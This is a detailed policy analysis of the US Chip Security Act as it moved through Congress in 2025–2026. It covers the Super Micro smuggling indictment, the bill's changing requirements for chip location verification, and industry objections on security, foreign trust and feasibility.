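The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new substitute version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after a Manhattan court unsealed the Super Micro indictment. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes the charges as giving the effort new urgency. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, argued that the country needed confidence that exported chips would not end up with the Chinese military, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC,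 Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

ZDNet Korea (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports a committee vote of 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government describes a voice vote. Both may be right, because committees sometimes approve a text by voice and record a roll call afterwards. Neither account mentions opposition.

ZDNet Korea calls the Super Micro case the decisive trigger. The indictment probably explains the timing and unanimity of the vote better than it explains the bill's wording, because the committee approved a much looser bill than the one Cotton had introduced ten months before the charges. The March text, as Rehman quotes it, required a mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable". Periodic audits would meet this requirement. According to ZDNet Korea, the text counted companies' existing security practices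 as mechanisms and did not require location tracking or remote shut-off. It did give Commerce a year to finish a rule on reporting unauthorised movements and changes of user.

Some senators wanted faster action. After the indictment, Warren and others wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to suspend and review the licences for all Nvidia AI chips and servers going to China and Southeast Asia, ZDNet Korea reports.

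### The budget office's estimate

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March text of the bill would cost BIS $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The money would pay for the equivalent of ten full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to write the regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. BIS would get the money only if Congress appropriated it.

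The estimate has no separate item for investigating chips that fail a check. If a million chips were abroad and 1% kept failing, each of the ten employees would have 1,000 alerts on top of the work CBO counted. The estimate is probably fair for a rule that relies on paperwork and occasional audits, but too low for one that continuously produces location data.

CBO also found that the bill would cost private companies less than $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats such a mandate as large. That total covers only companies that have no licence but would have to answer Commerce's requests for information. It excludes the cost of installing and running location checks and other security mechanisms, because CBO treated these as conditions of an export licence, which no exporter is entitled to.

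### How the June 2026 text would work

Huizenga tried again to add the Chip Security Act to the defence bill in the summer of 2026. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, sets deadlines that run from the day the bill becomes law. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026, the deadlines would be as follows.

| Step | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce starts its assessment | Day of enactment | 31 December 2026 |
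| Commerce reports to Congress | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes a rule | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Commerce issues the final rule, and the requirement begins | One year | 31 December 2027 |
| Commerce reports on possible improvements | Two years, then yearly for three years | 31 December 2028 onwards |

Under Cotton's original deadline, chips would have needed location verification by 29 June 2027, a month before the first report to Congress under the June text. Commerce has up to a year, and Rehman argues that people should press it to finish well before then. It could also finish late, since the text sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

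In the assessment, Commerce would identify possible mechanisms, analyse their costs and develop incentives for companies to adopt them. It would have to consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments, chip companies and outside experts. It would then recommend a set of mechanisms that could detect smuggling effectively, at a reasonable cost, without harming American technological leadership. In the report, Commerce would name the mechanisms it planned to propose, and could suggest allowing exports of chips with those mechanisms to more countries.

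In March the committee wanted reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires it "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in Commerce's own report. An unenthusiastic department could therefore limit what it has to require by recommending very little.

Commerce would have 60 days after the report to propose a rule. It would have to ask the public which companies the rule should cover and how they should share information securely, and explain how the rule would work in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad. Commerce would then have 95 days to finish the rule. The rule could use only techniques that were feasible when the act became law. A firmware check on existing chips would probably qualify, given the H100 demonstration. The rule could also vary by region and company, so Commerce could demand more from a new distributor in Thailand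 than from an American cloud company in Japan.

The June text lets Commerce decide whether companies must report failed checks. The final rule "may include" a requirement to inform BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a country of concern. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This trigger is broader than the one in Cotton's bill, because a chip's failure to respond would be enough, without credible information that it had moved. But Cotton's bill and the March substitute both made reporting compulsory. If Commerce leaves the requirement out, a company could lose contact with large numbers of chips without having to tell BIS.

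The June text also covers less than BIS's definition of diversion. The mechanism has to show whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo or another that Commerce adds. The 2025 versions would have required licence holders to report chips that reached the wrong user, wherever the chips were. Under the June text, a company in Johor that hid its Shenzhen parent could keep its chips there and pass every check.

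Two powers partly make up for this. Commerce could keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and could require anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting it to supply the information. Cotton's bill would have required this only of companies with a licence or other authorisation. The wider power would let BIS build the chip register it lacks, but wouldn't require it to.

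Commerce could use the waiver only if it determined, after consulting the other three departments, that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would also have to find that its other export-control powers had not solved the problem of foreign chips without such mechanisms competing in large numbers. Congress would receive a quantitative justification at least 30 days before the waiver took effect, but could stop the waiver only by passing a law.

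The rules of construction, which tell officials and courts how to read a law, cover the controls that most worry chipmakers. Nothing in the June text directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", one that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. The 2025 wording of this last exclusion referred to any "hardware-based" location check, so a chipmaker could have argued that it covered the landmark method, which relies on a key stored in the chip. The June wording removes that argument.

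These clauses are weaker than a ban on kill switches. Commerce could not cite this law as an order to install them, but the clauses do not change its older export-control powers. A later administration could try to make a shut-off function a condition of an export licence under the 2018 act.

Commerce would keep studying improvements after the rule took effect and would first report a year after the final rule. The studies would include the cost of defeating the mechanisms on a large scale, one of the most useful things to know about any location check. Commerce "may" then require stronger mechanisms, where Cotton's bill used "shall". The Defense Department would also report each year on how China's Rocket Force uses AI and exploits American chips, a subject the smuggling charges barely cover.

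### The Super Micro sales under the June text

In April 2025, Company-1 was allegedly sending half a billion dollars' worth of servers on to China in about three weeks. If a rule under the June text had applied then, Super Micro would have needed an accepted mechanism for every server it shipped to Company-1. Whether that would have exposed the scheme depends on which mechanism Commerce had chosen.

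The periodic on-site audits that the bill accepts could fail completely. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team allegedly counted dummy servers on a visit that appears to have been an audit of this kind. The Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* cites the dummy servers and the hair dryers as reasons to pass the bill, but these were tricks for getting through an inspection, and inspections are the first mechanism on the bill's list.

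Commerce could close this gap with a rule. The text requires "reliable" verification, so officials could reject any audit that did not involve choosing machines at random and switching them on. Rehman notes that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice, so the people being inspected can prepare. The workers filmed on 18 December evidently knew that the Commerce Department was coming.

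Company-1 would probably not have been able to use a company statement. The June text calls these statements "attestations", but they are written assurances from a company, not the signed messages that a chip can send. The US-headquartered company must keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. An American cloud company running its own data centre in Malaysia could meet that test. Super Micro could perhaps have met it while the servers were in its own buildings in Taiwan, but not after selling them. The text also allows statements from other entities that Commerce considers reliable. It does not make clear whether they too must control the chips, so a carelessly written rule might allow a false buyer to qualify.

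The landmark method would have worked best. Super Micro would have seen hundreds of machines stop responding or respond too late. But if the rule allowed 30 days to repair a faulty mechanism, all $510 million worth of servers could have left before the first report was due. The reports would have helped mainly by stopping later orders.

Somebody outside Super Micro would also have had to see the results. Liaw and Chang allegedly persuaded the company to lift its compliance holds, and they could have explained away missing replies in the same way. If the company had been required to report missing replies to BIS, it would not have been left to decide whether to accept their explanation. For this scheme, the words "may include" could matter more than the choice of mechanism.

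The bill would do less about chips bought inside the United States, because its requirements do not apply to chips in the country. Lenovo could have sold Hsu his 2,400 GPUs without any security mechanism if it understood that they would stay there. Exporting them would then have added one more violation to the several Hsu was already committing. Such chips would have the mechanism only if manufacturers found it simpler to put the same firmware on everything they sold.

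### Location tracking is not compulsory

Many summaries describe the 2025 bill as if it were still current. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* (2026) reports that the bill the committee passed "mandates location verification". FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, wrote the day before the vote that chips would need location verification mechanisms before export. On the morning of 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* described the bills under discussion as requiring location trackers on some chips.

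These descriptions fit Cotton's bill of May 2025 but not the March and June 2026 texts, which would require Commerce to choose a mechanism from a list that includes the timed location check. Commerce could choose that check for every exported chip if its report recommended it, or it could accept audits in every case. Eastland's description of the measure in the defence package, "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", is more accurate because it includes an alternative to location tracking.

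Warren, who supports the bill, also overstated how far it goes on tracking. She said before the December hearing that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The current text permits compulsory tracking but does not require it, so companies that oppose such tracking are partly objecting to a requirement the bill does not contain, and supporters who expect it may be disappointed by the rule.

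### From the House to the final negotiation

Each chamber of Congress prepares its own defence bill, and leaders of both then negotiate a single text for a final vote. The House passed its version on 22 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*. Huizenga had submitted his amendment to the Rules Committee, which chooses the amendments members may vote on, so submission alone did not put it in the bill.

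The Senate's version included the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China by companies in allied countries. In mid-October the Senate's text was still its Armed Services Committee's version, which *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares with the bill that the House had passed. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said in November that he would work to get the Senate's chip provisions into the final bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. This suggests that the House version lacked at least some of them.

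Negotiators may therefore have started from a text that differs from Huizenga's June amendment. Eastland's sources said that the three bills had changed very little, but did not say which version of the Chip Security Act they meant. The June text is the best guide to what the law might contain, but details such as the optional reporting duty could easily differ.

Two events in November strengthened the bill's supporters. Democrats won control of Congress, which put Jeffries in line to become Speaker of the House on 3 January. Then Huang resigned after the reports about the former Megaspeed executive, whom US intelligence had reportedly identified as a Chinese spy. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, called the allegation unfounded and intended to smear Beijing. Nvidia's board opened an inquiry into whether a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. President Trump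 helped arrange Huang's return later that month, Eastland reports.

Sponsors of all three bills used the affair to press their case. Senator Pete Ricketts cited Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed in calling for the Match Act, and Banks and Warren cited the scandal in a joint statement on their own bill. Foster wrote of his bill that it was "time to get it across the finish line". The espionage allegation seems to have made Nvidia's opposition easier to ignore, only a year after the company's lobbying helped defeat the Gain AI Act. The allegation has no bearing on whether a location check would work.

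The White House was also more involved than the year before. It added the provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, and officials gave technical advice on the Match Act, though Trump had not endorsed any of the bills when The Korea Times reported this. Nvidia also introduced a requirement that foreign neoclouds use its Fleet Intelligence software. Under the June text, Commerce could perhaps accept that software as a chip security mechanism if it were willing to treat Nvidia's servers as trusted landmarks. Sales to other customers would still need another mechanism.

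Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. Cotton's bill had gone to Scott's committee in 2025. Scott first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report. The outcome had looked uncertain that morning, when Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

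Scott approved the bills shortly before he opened the hearing at which Huang acknowledged the smuggling, so the admission can't have persuaded him, although the prospect of a televised hearing may have helped. Huang's answers did give supporters material for the votes ahead. He told senators that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the Gain AI Act, a bill with a similar aim, and reminded Huang that he had called it "detrimental" to the country. Huang said he did not recall the remark, which he had made to reporters at the Capitol a year earlier, and did not know the bill's details.

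Congressional leaders expected to release the full package within days of Scott's approval. Both chambers would then have to pass it, and the president would have to sign it. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign the bill with almost anything attached, because he wants the military spending and money for the war with Iran. If the package failed to become law before the new Congress met on 3 January, the Chip Security Act would lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

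## Objections on security, foreign trust and practicality, and the replies

Much of the detailed criticism of the Chip Security Act concerns Cotton's May 2025 version. The text has changed so much since then that some of these objections no longer apply. Others apply to any scheme in which a chip reports its location, including the one Nvidia now requires of some customers.

### Whether a location check would help attackers

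Nvidia made the best-known security objection in an August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argued that a built-in control would be a single point of failure, because an attacker who learned to use it could shut down GPUs in many places at once, including the ones in MRI machines and air-traffic radar. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

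Nvidia cites the Clipper chip as an example. The US National Security Agency introduced it in 1993 to encrypt voice calls and data. The government would hold a copy of each chip's key so that investigators could decrypt users' communications. Nvidia says researchers found fundamental flaws in the system and that the government's access weakened users' confidence in it. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US nonprofit, only one commercial phone included the chip.

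The Center applied the argument to location checks. American and allied governments use the same chips that companies export, so an attacker who found a flaw in the checking function could learn where sensitive machines are or use the flaw to disable them. Old chips might keep the flaw for years, and security teams already struggle to protect equipment that manufacturers no longer update.

Supporters reply that a timing check needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, as Transformer pointed out. The chip signs a random number and sends it back, and nothing in the exchange can make it stop computing. The comparison with Clipper also fails because the keys are handled differently. Anyone who stole the government's store of Clipper keys could have decrypted other people's calls. A landmark server needs only the chip's public certificate, so someone who broke into every landmark would get no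 secret keys.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a Clipper user could send false access data and keep the encryption, leaving investigators unable to listen. The Center says the flaw allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor, but it let users get round the control. Clipper is therefore better evidence that people will evade a control they dislike than that outsiders will take it over.

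Some security risk remains because a location check adds code that handles messages from outside the building. A bug in that code could give an intruder a foothold on the GPU, even if the check only returns a signature. The owner also has to let the messages through a firewall, but if the chip starts the exchange, the owner can reduce the exposure by allowing only outgoing messages to a short list of landmarks. Under the June 2026 text, Commerce could also keep a record of every chip's location and user, which a foreign intelligence service might value more than access to any one chip. These are ordinary risks of network software and government databases, and they call for careful engineering, but they are very different from the remote shutdown that Nvidia described.

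Supporters sometimes overstate their case too. The CAIS Action Fund says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring them.

Nvidia's argument applies much better to Foster's next bill. He plans to propose in the new year that advanced GPUs need a licence to operate, which each chip would have to verify before it could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). That is close to a kill switch, since refusing the licence would disable the chip. The licence would probably rely on the same keys as a location check, so it is reasonable to accept the check but worry that a licence requirement will follow. That step would not be automatic, however. Earlier proposals for geofences and kill switches met strong industry resistance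 and stalled or lost most of their force, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*.

### Whether foreign buyers would leave

In Transformer's interpretation, Nvidia sees backdoors and tracking as one commercial problem, because both could make overseas customers distrust its products. The company had a recent reason to worry, since on 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China had summoned it and demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, Fortune (2025) reported. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for location tracking and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature tracking and remote shutdown technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025).

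No US law required tracking at the time, so Beijing based its argument on a proposal alone. CSIS treats the episode as an early example of the backlash that security features can provoke, and notes that it came only weeks after the Trump administration let H20 sales resume.

It is hard to attribute lost sales to the backdoor dispute. Nvidia said in August 2026 that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Other causes explain this at least as well as the dispute does. The US government had restricted what Nvidia could sell, and Beijing wanted its companies to buy domestic processors. In January 2026, six months after the summons, China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy H200s, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner.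 Officials who believed that Washington could switch the chips off would have been taking a serious risk by allowing this, though they may have needed the computing power badly enough to accept it.

The Act mainly concerns chips sold to countries other than China, so any harm to American sales would mostly be in those countries. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, expects Chinese companies to advertise their products as "tracking-free". American allies would then have to choose between better hardware and hardware they think is more private. He calls the allies' existing worries about US technology unfounded, but says some countries are already replacing American software with open-source alternatives because of them.

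CSIS compares the problem of foreign trust to the one facing the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have cancelled or reconsidered purchases, partly because of cost and partly because of concern that the United States could control the aircraft through its software. CSIS expects chip companies in Europe and Israel to gain customers because of similar concern about American chips.

Companies that reject Nvidia have fewer alternatives than governments that reject the F-35, which can buy a European fighter. Huawei and other Chinese companies were still far behind their American rivals in quality and scale in 2025, according to Transformer. European or Israeli designers might not be able to offer an untracked alternative either. US law generally treats a chip as an American-controlled item if TSMC makes it and it meets the performance thresholds, so the Act's requirement would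 probably cover their chips. Huawei would remain the main untracked rival. That limits the near-term risk, but Chinese output will grow, and a reputation for surveillance could outlast the shortage of alternatives.

Both sides' predictions about sales come mostly from people with money at stake. Industry executives say that mandatory tracking would discourage export deals, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. But six companies told congressional leaders in June 2026 that it would lead to faster export approvals and larger deals, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. NBC News noted that the companies would probably benefit. One of them, GeoComply, already sells location checks to streaming and betting companies.

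The case for larger sales depends on Washington giving something in return. In the draft Act that the House Rules Committee (2025) published, the sponsors suggested that better detection could allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to more countries. The June 2026 text lets Commerce recommend such a change but does not oblige it to make one. The November 2026 rule makes this exchange more attractive to buyers, because a genuine Malaysian data centre must now wait for a licence, and evidence of where its chips are might shorten the wait.

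Neither CSIS nor ITI names a customer that cancelled an order over location tracking. This is weak evidence that none would, since buyers have not yet faced a mandate. ITI accepts that companies have valid commercial reasons to verify location but objects to the government requiring it. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether buyers would care that the government, rather than a company, required the checks.

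Flynn's complaint about workload checks is stronger. He wrote in March 2026 that the latest version of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", under which cloud companies might have to report what their customers compute. A foreign ministry could probably accept that Washington knows which country its chips are in and still refuse to reveal what it uses them for. The June text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) requires Commerce to look for mechanisms that could show whether a chip "has been illegally diverted or accessed". "Accessed" could cover remote use, so a milder form of the objection still applies.

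### Untested methods and a short deadline

Transformer reported that in July 2025 trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and TechNet wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee asking for a full review of feasibility and standards before any legislation. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026), the SIA's president, John Neuffer, said its members could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". Nvidia and AMD belong to the SIA.

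The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a broad business lobby, seems to have had other priorities that autumn. The first changes it asks for in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, dated 6 October 2026, concern share buybacks and the Pentagon's rights to contractors' technical data.

CSIS gives the fullest practical case against the Act. Nobody has built the worldwide network of trusted servers that the Act would need. Many data centres have no outside connection, and large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that sends no signal may just be disconnected or switched off. CSIS also reports critics' argument that adversaries could fool the proposed checks with proxies or artificial delays, especially a state such as China that controls network infrastructure. Major design changes take two to three years, so the original 180-day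 deadline looked unrealistic.

The timetable argument assumes that chips need redesigning. James Petrie claims that Nvidia's processors already contain the key for location checks, in which case the work would mainly be a firmware update. His employer, the Future of Life Institute, also funds the publisher of Transformer, which reported the claim. CSIS cites both the $500 million cost of designing an advanced GPU and an estimate of under $1 million for the firmware. If Petrie is right, the firmware estimate is the relevant one.

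The June text resolves much of the remaining objection to the timetable by allowing a year and limiting the rule to techniques that are already feasible. But if Commerce used all the time allowed for its report and proposed rule, companies would have only 95 days between seeing the proposal and having to comply, about half the period that critics of the first bill called too short. Companies could comply in that time if the rule accepted audits or written statements. If Commerce required timing checks for every chip, it would need to say so early or phase in the requirement.

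Evidence is growing that the method is feasible. Foster said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's account of an MIT Technology Review interview. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. A co-sponsor's memory of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with Nvidia's later conduct. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly uses a similar method to track its own AI chips across its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that signals from the chips would be the cheapest of the Act's options, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista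 que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

Alphabet owns both the chips and the buildings, though, so nobody inside is trying to fool the check. The SIA is wrong if "infeasible" means that the chips cannot answer, but it has a much better case if the word means that nobody knows how well the check would work against a hostile owner. Commerce could settle much of this by putting several thousand GPUs in ordinary Southeast Asian data centres, paying a team to fake their locations, and publishing the results. The industry groups have a fair complaint, however, that the June text would not require Commerce to report on the cost of defeating the mechanisms until a year after the final rule.

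Several of the practical problems have answers that depend on the design:

- **Proxies and added delays** can deceive a check based on internet addresses, but in a timing check they only lengthen the reply.
- **Idle chips** matter if a regulator expects a reply every day. If each chip had to answer once every few months, a cloud company could switch on its spare machines in turn.
- **Offline data centres** could use on-site audits, as the CAIS Action Fund points out. A smuggler could also claim to run an offline site, so a claim of that kind should lead to an early inspection.

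### Smugglers who adapt

Smugglers could get around even a well-tested check by stealing keys, keeping the chips offline or buying them inside the United States. They could also leave the chips in Singapore under the control of a Chinese company, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that a location report would not distinguish that company's server from one run by Google. The Act would help find diverted chips but would not disable them, as Infobae notes. On this view, the checks would burden honest customers without stopping serious smugglers.

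A check can deter people without catching all of them, because a large smuggler needs to buy repeatedly. Suppose that a false buyer plans 24 monthly orders, that each delivered order has the same chance of exposing the scheme, and that the seller stops shipping as soon as it does. The expected number of orders delivered is:

orders = (1 − (1 − p)^24) ÷ p

If each order has a 10% chance of exposing the buyer, the buyer receives about 9 orders on average instead of 24. If the chance is 50%, it receives 2. The buyer could start again with a new shell company, but at 50% it would have to do so about a dozen times to complete 24 orders. Each new company would need a convincing address, a lease and a seller willing to deal with it.

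These assumptions favor the check. A smuggler with a reliable way to fake replies can use it on every order, so the chance of exposure might be close to zero each time instead of an independent 10%. A seller that keeps shipping for six months after a warning could lose six more orders' worth of chips, and BIS took far longer than six months in the Megaspeed case. Deterrence therefore depends at least as much on responding quickly to warnings as on timing the replies accurately.

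Combining several methods makes any single trick less useful. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with timing checks, then sending inspectors or asking for a live video tour when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to stage, and they warn that an operator could use AI to generate the footage. A buyer who could fake a signature would then also have to show the machines to someone who chose which ones to test. A gap remains before installation, when the chips are in boxes and can't respond to checks.

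Some smugglers would switch to renting computing power abroad. That would be a partial success for US policy, because BIS could order a data centre in Johor to stop serving a customer but has no such power over a server in Shenzhen. Others would place smaller orders, which are harder to notice but give a Chinese developer fewer chips at a time and more brokers to pay. The objection applies most to buyers with a government's resources and least to the commercial middlemen who appear in the court cases.

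### Nvidia's own tracking requirement

Nvidia has since adopted a form of the tracking that its trade association opposed. It began in Southeast Asia, where computing providers reportedly had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, who get preferred access to its chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). The wider rule of 30 November for foreign neoclouds would let customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", as quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

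Nvidia presumably would not ask customers for location data that it thought worthless, so the decision makes it harder for the industry to call tracking infeasible. It is weaker evidence that the data would remain reliable if a smuggler tried to fake it. Nvidia may have been responding mainly to pressure from Congress, since it made the announcement three days before Huang's public hearing.

The decision also weakens the argument about foreign trust, at least for Nvidia's own customers. Flynn had distinguished between commercial tracking and a government mandate, but Nvidia's requirement is a private contract term that also serves government audits. If foreign buyers object to American monitoring, they now have reason to object to Nvidia's version. Sales to neoclouds over the next year will therefore be better evidence of whether monitoring puts off foreign buyers than anything China did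 in 2025, although shortages of AI chips could hide some of the dissatisfaction.

The requirement is consistent with what Nvidia said about kill switches. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot disable a GPU or change how it behaves. But in August 2025 Nvidia defended monitoring software partly on the grounds that it was optional and under the user's control. A neocloud that must install the program to buy chips has much less choice, so Nvidia has given up part of that defence.

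Opponents of the Act could argue that Nvidia's rule now makes a law unnecessary. That holds only if Nvidia enforces the rule against customers it wants to keep, and it has not disclosed any enforcement procedure or penalty, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Its own counting has also been less complete than it claimed. In the autumn of 2026 Huang said that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one", Tom's Hardware reported, but in December he told senators that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections. Nvidia could also drop its rule when attention in Washington moves elsewhere, and the rule does not bind AMD. Under the Act, Commerce would set one rule for both companies, so a customer could not avoid tracking by changing American suppliers.
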